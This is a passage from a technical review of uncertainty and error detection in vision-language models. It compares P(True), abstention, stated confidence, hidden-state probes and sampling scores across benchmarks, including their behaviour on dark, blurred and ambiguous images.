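P(True) avoids number-formatting errors, and it can distinguish between answers that would get the same stated confidence. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to writing "100" as its confidence and 0.4 to writing "80". At the temperature of 0.1 that Seifi and colleagues used, it would write "100" about 98% of the time. A model that gave "100" a probability of 0.99 would also write "100", so the stated confidence would not show the difference.

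P(True) can also catch errors that entropy and sampling miss. When Qwen3-VL-8B got a city on a map wrong, P(True) was only 0.01, and when Qwen3-VL-32B got the material of a door wrong, it was 0.00. The self-check is a separate question with its own probabilities, so a model can reject an answer even if it gives that answer every time it is sampled. However, these are selected examples, and P(True) did worse than token entropy on multiple-choice questions overall.

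P(True) is also not a reliable estimate of the chance that an answer is right. Before recalibration, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.25, only slightly better than the 0.29 for stated confidence.

### Answering "unknown"

An "unknown" reply is a fairly reliable sign of error, but most errors do not produce one. Abstention has only two values, so its AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h - f}{2},$$

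where $h$ is the share of wrong answers on which the model abstains and $f$ is the share of right answers on which it does so. On the sentence-length questions of FSVQA, models abstained 13.3% of the time, accuracy was 68.7% and the AUROC was 0.67. Together, these figures imply that $h$ was about 37% and $f$ about 3%. About six in seven abstentions would then have been on wrong answers, while nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers went unflagged. The estimate is rough because it combines averages over twelve models.

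This explains how abstention can rank answers poorly on its own and still improve other scores by catching errors those scores miss. But abstention cannot rank the answers that remain. On the brief MM-Vet questions, its AUROC was 0.66, but its coverage at 20% risk was zero because too many of the remaining answers were wrong.

Abstention was much less common on some kinds of question than on others:

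| Benchmark | Answer format | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Multiple choice | 4.8% |
| MMMU | Multiple choice | 6.2% |
| MM-Vet | Brief, own words | 16.8% |
| FSVQA | Sentence | 13.3% |
| MM-Vet | Detailed | 3.3% |
| LLaVA-Bench | Long | 5.6% |

Seifi and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions push models to pick an option. Their prompt may have added to this pressure, since it told models to answer only with an option number and then allowed them to reply "unknown". When they removed the options from ScienceQA and MMMU, abstention's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.65, which supports their explanation, although the questions also became harder. On MM-Vet, the request for a detailed answer probably discouraged a one-word "unknown".

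Some of the errors that abstention caught on FSVQA were on questions that a photograph may not settle, such as "Is the cat mad?" and whether a man with a bike is tired. The reference answers to such questions are partly guesses, so "unknown" may be a better answer.

A fixed threshold can make a two-valued score useless. On ScienceQA, the threshold for InternVL2-2B's abstentions gave the right decision only 15.9% of the time, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy. The two figures add up to almost 100%, so the threshold probably flagged every answer. Seifi and colleagues chose the threshold on a mixed sample of benchmarks, and InternVL2-2B got about half of its answers wrong overall.

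### Is the failure specific to images?

In an early study, *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) asked VLMs to state their confidence on questions about images and found them severely overconfident. Some closed models have since done much better, including o3 in tests by Xuan and colleagues and Gemini 3.1 Pro on screenshots. The open models tested by Seifi and colleagues still mostly state maximum confidence, even in the newer Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 series.

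Text-only models had the same problem earlier. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested five models on eight sets of text questions. Most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and the researchers suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. The average ECE was above 0.377 for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna. The VLM study found a larger share at exactly 100%, but its models and prompts also differed, so the comparison does not show that images worsen the clustering near the top.

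Images may add another source of overconfidence. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language habits can outweigh weak visual evidence, so a model becomes confident about an object that is not there. This would explain why stated confidence can stay high when a model misreads an image, but it cannot explain the clustering on text.

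### How much the wording matters

The number at which confidence clusters depends partly on the prompt. In Seifi and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-VL-2B stated the maximum confidence in 56.2% of its readable replies. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* used a prompt with worked examples, and the same model almost always stated 90%. The questions also differed, but the paper acknowledges that the prompt may have produced part of this pattern. With SmolVLM, another small model, even the best of three prompts produced a readable figure in only one of five trials.

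Wording also affects the probabilities of answer options. Liu, Wang and He (2025), in *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, showed GPT-4o an image with two true and two false descriptions and asked it to pick a true one. Averaging the option probabilities over ten rewordings of the prompt gave AUROCs of 0.776 and 0.651 on two datasets, compared with 0.723 and 0.602 for ten repetitions of one prompt. P(True) is also an option probability, so averaging over several wordings might improve it, though this would require more runs.

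### When P(True) falls below chance

*VLM-UQBench* tested whether scores separate flawed inputs from clean ones and found that P(True) can rank them in the wrong order. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the AUROC was 0.27 for poor images, 0.26 for poor questions and 0.43 for questions the image did not settle. The model therefore tended to give "True" a higher probability when the input was flawed.

The researchers had not stored this model's answers, so the prompt contained only the question. Without an answer, the model had nothing to judge as true or false, which makes the result hard to interpret. But the missing answer cannot fully explain it, because Gemma 4 12B scored 0.29, 0.26 and 0.33 with its answer included.

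Refusals may explain much of Gemma's result. Gemma declined to answer 71% of the questions with poor images, compared with 3% of those with clean images. A reply that the photograph is too blurry to read may well be true, so a high P(True) would be reasonable even though the input is poor. When the researchers added "Answer with a short phrase" to the prompt, refusals fell and the AUROC for poor images rose from 0.29 to 0.79. Moving the instruction in front of the question had little effect.

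Reversing the score would not be a safe fix. It would raise Gemma's score on poor questions from 0.26 to 0.74, but Qwen3.5-9B already scored 0.77 on them without reversal. A developer would need labelled examples to know which direction to use for a new model or prompt.

### Separate confidence for the image and the reasoning

A single confidence figure can hide a model's doubt about the image. If a model has a 60% chance of reading a chart correctly and a 95% chance of reasoning correctly from that reading, its chance of doing both is 57%. A confidence figure based mostly on the reasoning would be far too high. In tests by Xuan and colleagues, prompting a model to rate its description of the picture before answering helped somewhat.

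Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, go further and use reinforcement learning to train models to state visual confidence and reasoning confidence separately. With separate scores, a user could tell whether to retake a photograph or check the reasoning. They report better calibration, but *VLM-UQBench* left the method out because it found no released version for the two models it used. Zhao and colleagues instead train on images with key objects altered by different amounts, so that the model learns to state lower confidence when the visual evidence is weaker. They also report better calibration, along with closer agreement between stated confidence and the model's internal confidence.

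Training can improve a model's calibration without making its stated confidence depend on how it reached its answer. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested this dependence by comparing a model's confidence with and without access to its own reasoning. They also checked whether the model gave higher confidence to correct reasoning than to versions with errors in reading the image, in the logic or in the final answer. Stated confidence was largely insensitive to the reasoning, and calibration training sometimes made this worse. A model could correct itself repeatedly, reach a wrong answer and still report high confidence. ECE and AUROC do not detect this problem, and the methods that ranked best on ordinary calibration measures did not necessarily produce the confidence that best reflected the reasoning.

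## Probes on hidden states and the role of the vision encoder

A model's hidden states can contain signs that its answer is wrong even when its stated confidence is 100%, and researchers train probes to detect those signs. Probes usually beat scores that require no training on questions like those in the probes' training data, but they can lose most of that advantage on unfamiliar datasets. No study appears to have tested the vision encoder's role directly, so how much it matters is unknown.

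### How a probe is built

To build a probe, researchers run a VLM on a few thousand questions and save a hidden state for each, for example the 4,096 numbers that one layer computes at the last token of the prompt. They mark each answer right or wrong, then train a small classifier to predict the mark from the numbers. The simplest classifier is logistic regression,

$$p(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{\top} h + b)}},$$

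where $h$ is the hidden state and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Many probes use a small neural network instead. The last step is to test the classifier on new questions. With 4,096 numbers per question, a linear classifier can almost always fit 4,000 labels perfectly, even if they came from coin tosses, so its performance on the training questions is no guide.

Probes often use the hidden state of the last prompt token because it is available before the model starts to answer. A system can then pass a risky question to a stronger model without generating an answer first. But such a probe scores the question, not the answer. If the model samples "4" once and "5" the next time, both answers get the same score. Other probes, such as SAPLMA, use hidden states from the answer.

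Probes are the only family of uncertainty methods that needs both access to the network's internals and labelled answers. A probe also works only on the model it was trained on, because hidden states differ in size and meaning between models.

Density methods use the same hidden states but need no right-or-wrong labels. They fit a distribution to states from a reference set and score a new state by its distance from the typical ones. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

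$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the reference states and $\Sigma$ their covariance. It measures distance relative to the usual spread. If states vary with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 5 counts as 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second.

An unusual hidden state doesn't always indicate an error. A clear photograph of a rare instrument may produce one even when the model names the instrument correctly. A photograph of an ordinary kitchen table may produce a typical state even though the model could miss a cup hidden behind a jug. Subtracting a background distance, which helped in ARGUS, removes some of the unusualness unrelated to the task.

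### Learning the question type instead of the error

As with stated confidence on IsoBench, pooling different kinds of question can give a probe a good AUROC even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within each kind. For example, if a model gets 60% of 500 counting questions wrong and 10% of 500 yes-or-no questions wrong, a probe that recognises only the type of question has an AUROC of 0.77 on the whole test. Its AUROC within each type is 0.5, so it would be useless to someone who asks only counting questions.

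Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, warn that topic words, answer length and question style can all become shortcuts of this kind. They tried to predict whether a model would have given the same answer without the image. To reduce the shortcuts, they reworded each question four times and looked for cases where the wording changed the outcome, which gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels. On these pairs, logistic regression was right 72% of the time for one model and 61% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. Using a similar design to predict wrong answers would be a stricter test than most probe studies use.

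### Where errors become readable

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes at three points in the pipeline to find where errors first become detectable. The first probe used the average of the vision encoder's output vectors. The second used the hidden state of the last image token inside the language model, and the third used the hidden state of the last query token, just before the answer begins.

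They ran eight open-weight VLMs on 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, about two-thirds of them yes-or-no questions. Without seeing the image, GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference and marked it as a hallucination if it invented objects, contradicted the reference or was completely wrong. Its marks matched the consensus of three human annotators in 97% of 200 sampled cases. Each probe, a small neural network, was trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest. The table gives the AUROC for each model.

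| Model | Encoder output | Last image token, final layer | Last query token, first layer | Last query token, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Molmo 7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 multimodal | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
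| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| FastVLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Picking the best layer for each model raises the averages to 0.70 for the image token and 0.89 for the query token. FastVLM is the only model whose query token did worse than its image features.

The large rise in AUROC comes at the point where the question enters, so it does not establish that most errors arise in the language model, after the encoder. The encoder never receives the question. In the standard design, the image tokens come before the question and each hidden state depends only on earlier tokens, so the image token's hidden state contains no information about the question either. Probes on the encoder and the image token therefore give every question about a photograph the same score, even if the model gets one right and another wrong.

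Some of the query token's advantage probably comes from recognising the kind of question. Three models already reached an AUROC of 0.86 in the first layer, where the language model has barely begun to combine the question with the image. Hallucination rates also differed greatly between the eight question domains, averaging 46.9% for video and time but only 7.1% for attributes such as colour. A score based only on a question's domain would have an AUROC of about 0.64, not far below the 0.69 from encoder features. Within individual domains, the average AUROC of the query-token probes ranged from 0.46 to 0.86, always below the overall average of 0.87.

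The split between training and test data may have raised the probes' scores too. Kogilathota and colleagues balanced it by type of hallucination but do not report keeping all questions about the same image on one side of the split, so the probes could have been trained on images from the test set. They also did not test the probes on an unseen benchmark.

The results are even weaker evidence about perceptual errors, because the labels do not separate misread images from missing knowledge or bad reasoning. If the encoder misses a cup, a probe may detect the error only once the question asks about cups. Averaging the encoder's output also dilutes small details. A cup that fills 2 of 784 image squares contributes about a quarter of one percent of the average, so poor probe performance on that average does not show that the encoder registered the cup. The experiment identifies where in the model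 a probe can predict an error, which may be later than where the error occurred.

At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on the test set, the query-token probes caught 57% to 80% of hallucinations for the seven models other than FastVLM, but 43% to 51% of their warnings were false alarms. Running a probe took 10 to 15 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time needed to generate 100 tokens.

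### How much training adds

On individual benchmarks, probes beat simple token-level scores by a wide margin. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain hidden-state probe with average entropy and average token probability on four VLMs. On yes-or-no questions about objects, the probe's average AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.78 for the better token-level score. On a set of image captions, the figures were 0.72 and 0.57. Comparisons with sampling scores are a harder test for probes, as are datasets they were not trained on.

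#### BICR: contrasting real and blank images

An ordinary probe learns only from examples in which the model has the image, so it may not learn to tell an answer based on the image from one based on language habit. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, address this with a method called BICR. For each training question, they save the hidden state at the last prompt token twice, once with the real image and once with a black one. The probe learns to predict whether the answer to the real image is right, with an added penalty if its confidence is not higher for the real image than for the black one:

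$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \frac{1}{n_{+}} \sum_{i\,:\,\text{right}} \max\bigl(0,\ \gamma - (c_i^{\text{image}} - c_i^{\text{blank}})\bigr).$$

Here $c$ is the probe's confidence, $n_{+}$ is the number of right answers and $\gamma$ is the target gap between confidence with the image and without it. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, confidences of 0.8 with the image and 0.7 without it give a penalty of 0.1, while 0.8 and 0.5 give no penalty. A third term in the training objective improves calibration. Once trained, the probe needs only the real image.

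The penalty applies to every right answer, including those the model could have guessed without the image, so it does not directly teach the probe which answers depended on the image. The paper describes the difference between the two hidden states as a proxy for use of the image.

They trained on 20,000 questions from GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, and tested on new GQA questions and six other datasets. With all the test answers pooled, BICR had an average AUROC of 0.786 over five VLMs, compared with 0.766 for a plain probe and 0.656 for the best untrained score. But 71% of those answers came from GQA and POPE, which asks whether objects are present in photographs. When each dataset with at least 100 answers counted equally, BICR fell to 0.681, slightly below the plain probe at 0.684. The untrained score P(True) had 0.656, so BICR's gain over untrained scores shrank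 from 0.13 to 0.025.

The results for Qwen3-VL-8B show where the advantage went:

| Dataset | P(True) | Plain probe | BICR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (source of the training data) | 0.609 | 0.781 | 0.786 |
| POPE (objects in photographs) | 0.554 | 0.812 | 0.816 |
| GMAI-MMBench (medical images) | 0.606 | 0.684 | 0.647 |
| MME-Finance (financial charts) | 0.796 | 0.710 | 0.701 |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 0.690 | 0.658 | 0.663 |
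| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 0.686 | 0.658 | 0.665 |

BICR's largest gains were on GQA and the similar POPE. On the charts and the college-level questions of MMMU-Pro, P(True) did better than either probe. The untrained scores in this study were also all based on prompting, with no token entropy or sampling method, so the comparison may overstate what training adds.

The contrast with blank images probably adds less to BICR than the ablation suggests. Removing both extra terms from BICR's training objective lowered pooled AUROC from 0.786 to 0.753. The reduced method is nearly the same as the plain probe, which scored 0.766 after its own search for good settings. About a third of the drop may therefore come from poorer settings.

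BICR did better on calibration. With datasets weighted equally, its ECE was 0.138, compared with 0.213 for the plain probe and 0.356 for the best-calibrated untrained score.

#### HARMONY: adding text and probabilities

In *HARMONY*, Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained transformer with 113 million parameters to predict whether an answer is right. Its inputs are the words of the question and answer, the probability of each answer token, and the hidden states for the question and answer.

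The paper's reported gain of up to 5 points is over other trained methods. Compared with the best untrained score for each of four older VLMs, HARMONY's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.13 higher on A-OKVQA, which requires outside knowledge, and 0.09 to 0.16 higher on VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people. Many VizWiz questions cannot be answered from the photograph, and a trained classifier can learn to recognize them. Even with an AUROC of about 0.87 to 0.89 on VizWiz, HARMONY's coverage at 20% risk was only 0.20 to 0.41.

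The researchers also tested which inputs mattered, using LLaVA-13B on A-OKVQA:

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.595 |
| Text and token probabilities | 0.802 |
| Text and hidden states | 0.807 |
| All three | 0.837 |

Text alone was a weak predictor within this one dataset, so shortcuts in the wording explain little of the result. But the version with text and hidden states merely matched semantic entropy, which needs no labels and scored 0.808 on the same model and questions. The advantage came from combining the hidden states with token probabilities. The choice of layer also mattered, since AUROC for LLaVA-7B was 0.84 with a middle layer and 0.81 with the last.

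To test generalisation, Mushtaq and colleagues trained HARMONY on A-OKVQA and added questions from OK-VQA, a similar dataset, to the test set. AUROC fell as the share of new questions rose, though HARMONY stayed ahead of the other methods they compared. An untrained probability score also fell, which suggests that the new questions were harder to score as well as unfamiliar to the classifier. HARMONY needed about 2,000 labelled examples to match that score and about 6,000 to beat the best existing methods.

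#### Semantic Gaussian processes: training on agreement

Training does not require hidden states. Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes*, train a classifier on the pattern of agreement between sampled answers, so their method also works with closed models. A separate text encoder turns each answer into a vector of length 1. With the vectors as the columns of a matrix $\Phi$, the method computes the eigenvalues of

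$$G = \Phi^{\top}\Phi,$$

whose entries are the similarities between pairs of answers. If answers with the same meaning had identical vectors and all others were at right angles, the eigenvalues would be the sizes of the groups. Ten counts split 4-3-3 would give 4, 3, 3 and seven zeros, and ten identical answers would give 10 and nine zeros.

A Gaussian process classifier then uses the eigenvalues to estimate whether the answers are right. It draws on labelled cases with similar eigenvalue patterns and also gives an uncertainty for each estimate. Because real text vectors are imperfect, learning from the whole pattern of eigenvalues may work better than a fixed formula such as entropy. Like other sampling methods, this one can still miss errors that the model repeats in every sample.

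On four VLMs and six image datasets, the method averaged an AUROC of 0.788, against 0.765 for kernel language entropy, the best untrained score. The test also included SAPLMA, a comparison missing from both Seifi and colleagues' study and ARGUS. That probe scored 0.761, no better than kernel language entropy. Eigenscore, which uses hidden states without labels, reached 0.746 in its better version.

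Hoche and colleagues trained one classifier on answers from several models and datasets, then tested it on two text-only models and two text datasets it had not seen. Its AUROC was 0.796, compared with 0.795 for kernel language entropy. The agreement patterns it had learned still worked on text, but the classifier no longer improved noticeably on kernel language entropy, which needs no labels.

### What is known about the vision encoder

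The encoder might explain why a score works better on one VLM than on another. Testing this would require attaching several encoders in turn to the same language model, with the same training data and procedure. No published experiment of this kind appears to measure uncertainty.

Comparing finished models is not a substitute, as the five tested with BICR illustrate:

| Model | Encoder (image width in pixels) | Language model | BICR's pooled AUROC |
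|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | SigLIP (384) | DeepSeek, 4.5B active parameters | 0.811 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen's own (variable) | Qwen3 | 0.801 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | CLIP (336) | Vicuna-13B | 0.789 |
| Gemma 3 27B | SigLIP (896) | Gemma 3 | 0.766 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | InternViT (448) | Qwen3-14B | 0.764 |

The two models with encoders from the SigLIP family are 0.045 apart, nearly the full range in the table. They also differ in image resolution, language model, size and training data, any of which could affect both the errors and how easy they are to detect. The HALP results have the same problem. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that models such as Qwen2.5-VL, whose encoder features gave an AUROC of 0.79, register visual problems earlier than others. But each probe predicted a different model's errors, so the differences in AUROC between models may reflect which questions each model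 got wrong.

Yang and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison, because the models they tested have different encoders but language models from the same Qwen3 family. The weak link between stated confidence and reasoning held across these encoders, so a fault in one encoder is an unlikely explanation. Confidence responded least to mistakes in reading the image. However, the models also differ in their projectors and training, so the comparison cannot measure the encoder's effect.

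Ben-Levi and colleagues also tried probes on the encoder and projector, but these could not detect whether the model would have given the same answer without the image. That result was unavoidable for their matched pairs, because both questions in a pair use the same image and so the encoder's output is identical for both labels.

Even a controlled swap of the vision encoder would need careful interpretation, because a better encoder changes which errors remain. Suppose a model makes 400 errors, half on blurred images and half on clear ones. Errors on blurred images get a higher uncertainty score than a random correct answer 95% of the time, and errors on clear images do so 60% of the time. The AUROC is about 0.78. If a new encoder fixes all the errors on blurred images and the scores of correct answers barely change, the AUROC drops to about 0.60, although the model makes half as many errors.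 A useful experiment would therefore report accuracy alongside AUROC and compare the encoders on the questions the model gets wrong with both.

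## Errors of seeing: dark, blurred and ambiguous images

Uncertainty scores based on token probabilities or sampled answers usually rise when a photograph is poor, but they are worse at identifying which answers are wrong because of it. Stated confidence often barely changes. When an image contradicts associations the model learned in training, token entropy can even be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

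### A poor photograph and a wrong answer

Detecting a poor image is a different task from detecting a wrong answer, because a model may count the cups in a blurred photograph correctly and miscount them in a sharp one. A system that can detect poor images can ask the user for a better photograph, but it has to detect wrong answers to decide which ones to withhold.

When a test mixes sharp and blurred photographs, it is easy to confuse detecting blur with detecting wrong answers. A score that responds only to blur can have a good AUROC on such a test without showing which answers about the blurred photographs are wrong. A probe that recognises only the type of question has a similar problem.

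### Poor photographs, poor questions and mismatches

*VLM-UQBench* tests the detection of poor inputs on questions and photographs from VizWiz. In earlier work, five crowd workers had marked the reasons why people might disagree about the answer to each question. The benchmark's researchers used these votes, followed by a check by three experts, to build four sets:

| Set | Questions | What the crowd workers marked |
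|---|---|---|
| Clean | 150 | Few problems with the photograph or question |
| Poor image | 150 | At least four of five marked the photograph as low quality |
| Poor question | 150 | At least three marked the question as invalid or subjective |
| Mismatch | 122 | All five marked the question as ambiguous, or all five marked the answer as missing from the image |

All but nine of the mismatches are ambiguous questions. An example would be "What colour is this?" with a photograph of two shirts.

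The researchers tested nine VLMs with nine scores developed for text, and some of the models with five methods designed for VLMs. AUROC here is the chance that a flawed input gets a higher score than a clean one, whether or not the model answered correctly. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Score | Family | Poor image | Poor question | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Sampling | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
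| Lexical similarity | Sampling | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Whole-answer probability | Token-level | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Mean token entropy | Token-level | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| VAUQ | Token-level, with masking | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| BICR | Probe | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

Lexical similarity compares the wording of the sampled answers. The VAUQ and BICR figures come from a separate run with longer answers. Whole-answer probability scored only 0.78 on poor images in that run, so small differences between these figures and the other rows mean little.

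Token-level and sampling scores detected poor photographs fairly well, but P(True) ranked them in the wrong order. Answer length may explain part of the scores' success, since length alone separated many flawed inputs from clean ones.

BICR, the probe that Khanmohammadi and colleagues train with real and black images, had the best result on poor photographs but was close to chance on mismatches. The benchmark's researchers trained it on 430 questions about computer-generated scenes, so its training included no VizWiz photographs. Its results also depended heavily on the model. It scored 0.80 on mismatches with Gemma 4 12B, but was near chance on all three kinds of flaw with the older LLaVA-1.5-7B.

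Mismatches were the hardest flaw for semantic entropy on every model except Gemma, eight of the nine tested. Semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.81 on mismatches and from 0.67 to 0.87 on poor images. Because the sets are small, each AUROC has a margin of error of 0.04 to 0.07. The gap for a single model could therefore be due to chance, but its repetition across models is better evidence.

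One possible reason is that neither the photograph nor the question looks faulty by itself. If one of the two shirts is more prominent, a model may describe that shirt every time, and the samples will agree. A controlled test supports the idea that ambiguity raises sampling scores when it makes the answers differ. The researchers removed details from questions about scenes of simple solids. One question asked about the shape of a yellow metal object. Without the word "yellow", the question could refer to either a cube or a sphere, because both were metal.

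For Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL, the share of cases in which scores rose was about 28 percentage points higher after this change than after an edit that left only one possible answer. Some of the rise came from answers that listed several objects, which is a sensible response to an ambiguous question.

### What damage to an image does to the scores

The benchmark also alters clean inputs and compares uncertainty scores for the same question before and after. Its uncertainty reflection rate is the share of inputs whose uncertainty score rises after the alteration. Sampling scores vary even on an unchanged input, and ties count as no rise, so an alteration with no effect gives a rate of about 0.45 to 0.48. The next table averages three sampling scores over several alteration strengths and datasets.

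| Alteration | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Blur | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Darker or brighter | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Changes in brightness had the lowest rate of the seven kinds of image damage on all four models. The researchers set the strength of each kind by eye, so the order may partly reflect differences in severity. Milder edits that should not affect the answer, such as light compression or a thin crop, left the rate within 0.02 of its normal level, so the scores do not rise after every change to the input.

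To test whether the scores also detect the resulting errors, the researchers used 462 questions from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes whose contents are known exactly. The questions covered the objects' attributes, number, existence and positions. An error counted as new if the model was right about the original image and wrong about the altered one. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, blur had the largest effect on counting. The model got 98.7% of the counting questions right on clean images, and blur turned 49.3% of its counting answers from right to wrong.

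The benchmark's other measure, the hallucination consistency coefficient, is the correlation between the change in a score and whether the answer became wrong. A positive value means scores rose more, on average, where the alteration caused an error. The coefficient was significantly positive in only 693 of 1,902 combinations of model, score, alteration and question type, and significantly negative in 115. Many of the others are inconclusive because 597 of the combinations had fewer than ten new errors.

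AUROC gives a clearer picture. Among questions that the model had answered correctly before the alteration, the change in score separated new errors from answers that stayed right with a median AUROC of 0.60. The score on the altered input alone did better, at 0.69. The medians were similar for token-level and sampling scores:

| Score | Change in score | Score on the altered input |
|---|---|---|
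| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Whole-answer probability | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The change in score may do worse than the score on the damaged image because it ignores how uncertain the model was to begin with. Suppose damage raises one question's uncertainty score from 0.9 to 1.0 and another's from 0.1 to 0.4. The change makes the second answer look riskier, although the first had little room to rise and still has the higher score. A working system would normally have only the damaged image anyway, so the score on that image is the more useful measure.

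Each of these comparisons uses one kind of damage at one strength, so detecting blur does not improve a score's result. This makes the task harder than separating poor photographs from clean ones, and 0.69 is probably closer to what a user with a consistently poor camera would get. Changes in score were only weakly correlated with new errors, even for a probe. For altered images on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the median correlation was 0.14 for BICR, the probe, and 0.15 for mean token entropy.

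### Photographs in low light

A study of two small models, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, shows how badly scores can fail when an image is very dark. It used 100 photographs of food, each with four possible names for the dish. The photographs appeared in their original form and with six kinds of damage at three levels of severity. Token confidence was the mean probability of the tokens in the answer. The results for Qwen2-VL-2B include:

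| Photographs | Accuracy | Wrong answers | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Mild low light | 0.99 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Moderate low light | 0.92 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 0.22 | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Severe glare | 0.87 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe motion blur | 0.93 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |

In severe low light, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Mean stated confidence fell by only 0.029, to 0.87, and token confidence fell by 0.057. The AUROC of token confidence dropped to 0.62 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.75). SmolVLM, the other model, showed the same pattern. Its accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, and its AUROC was 0.54.

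The high AUROCs in the other conditions are weak evidence because the model made so few mistakes. On the original photographs, an AUROC of 0.92 means only that the model's single wrong answer had lower token confidence than about 92% of its right ones. Severe low light was the only condition with many errors, and token confidence did poorly there. The multiple-choice format also gave the models no option to say a photograph was too dark.

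Adjusting the model's stated confidence to fit clean photographs made its calibration worse in severe low light. On the clean photographs, the model stated about 90% confidence but got 99% of its answers right, so a fitted temperature of 0.5 raised its confidence and reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, most answers were wrong, and the same adjustment raised confidence in them too, increasing ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

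The size of the collapse is uncertain. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), a follow-up, reports that the same model at full precision got 60% of the photographs right at the same level of darkness. Its marking rule explicitly allows replies that give only the name of the dish, so stricter marking may have lowered the earlier figure. But about 99% of this model's replies across all conditions contained a readable confidence figure, so few can have been bare names. The marking rule may therefore not explain the whole difference.

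The follow-up also shows that token confidence can respond to darkness. A compressed version of Qwen2-VL-7B got 80% of the severely darkened photographs right, and its token confidence had an AUROC of 0.89. Ferdous set a threshold at which the model answered 90% of the clean photographs and applied it unchanged to the dark ones. The model then answered only 39% of them, with no errors, but this was only about 39 answers, so the result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. Stated confidence stayed near chance at every level of low light, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.56.

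### Closed models and the option to decline

Larger closed models had shown a similar weakness in stated confidence. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do not Know*, tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all since superseded. They degraded images with random noise, blur or JPEG compression at five levels of severity. They used 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

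Accuracy fell as the damage increased while stated confidence stayed high, so ECE rose. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After a small amount of noise was added to the image, it reported nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. ECE rose only slightly for blur and compression on the easy questions, but clearly for all three kinds of damage on the hard ones. The study reports no AUROC, so it doesn't show whether correct answers still tended to get higher confidence than wrong ones. It also could not examine token probabilities, because the models did not expose them.

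In the counting tasks, models had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true number. In most conditions, fewer than 25% of the ranges contained it. The models' best guesses were often reasonably close, but their ranges were far too narrow. The models were overconfident about counts even when the images were undamaged.

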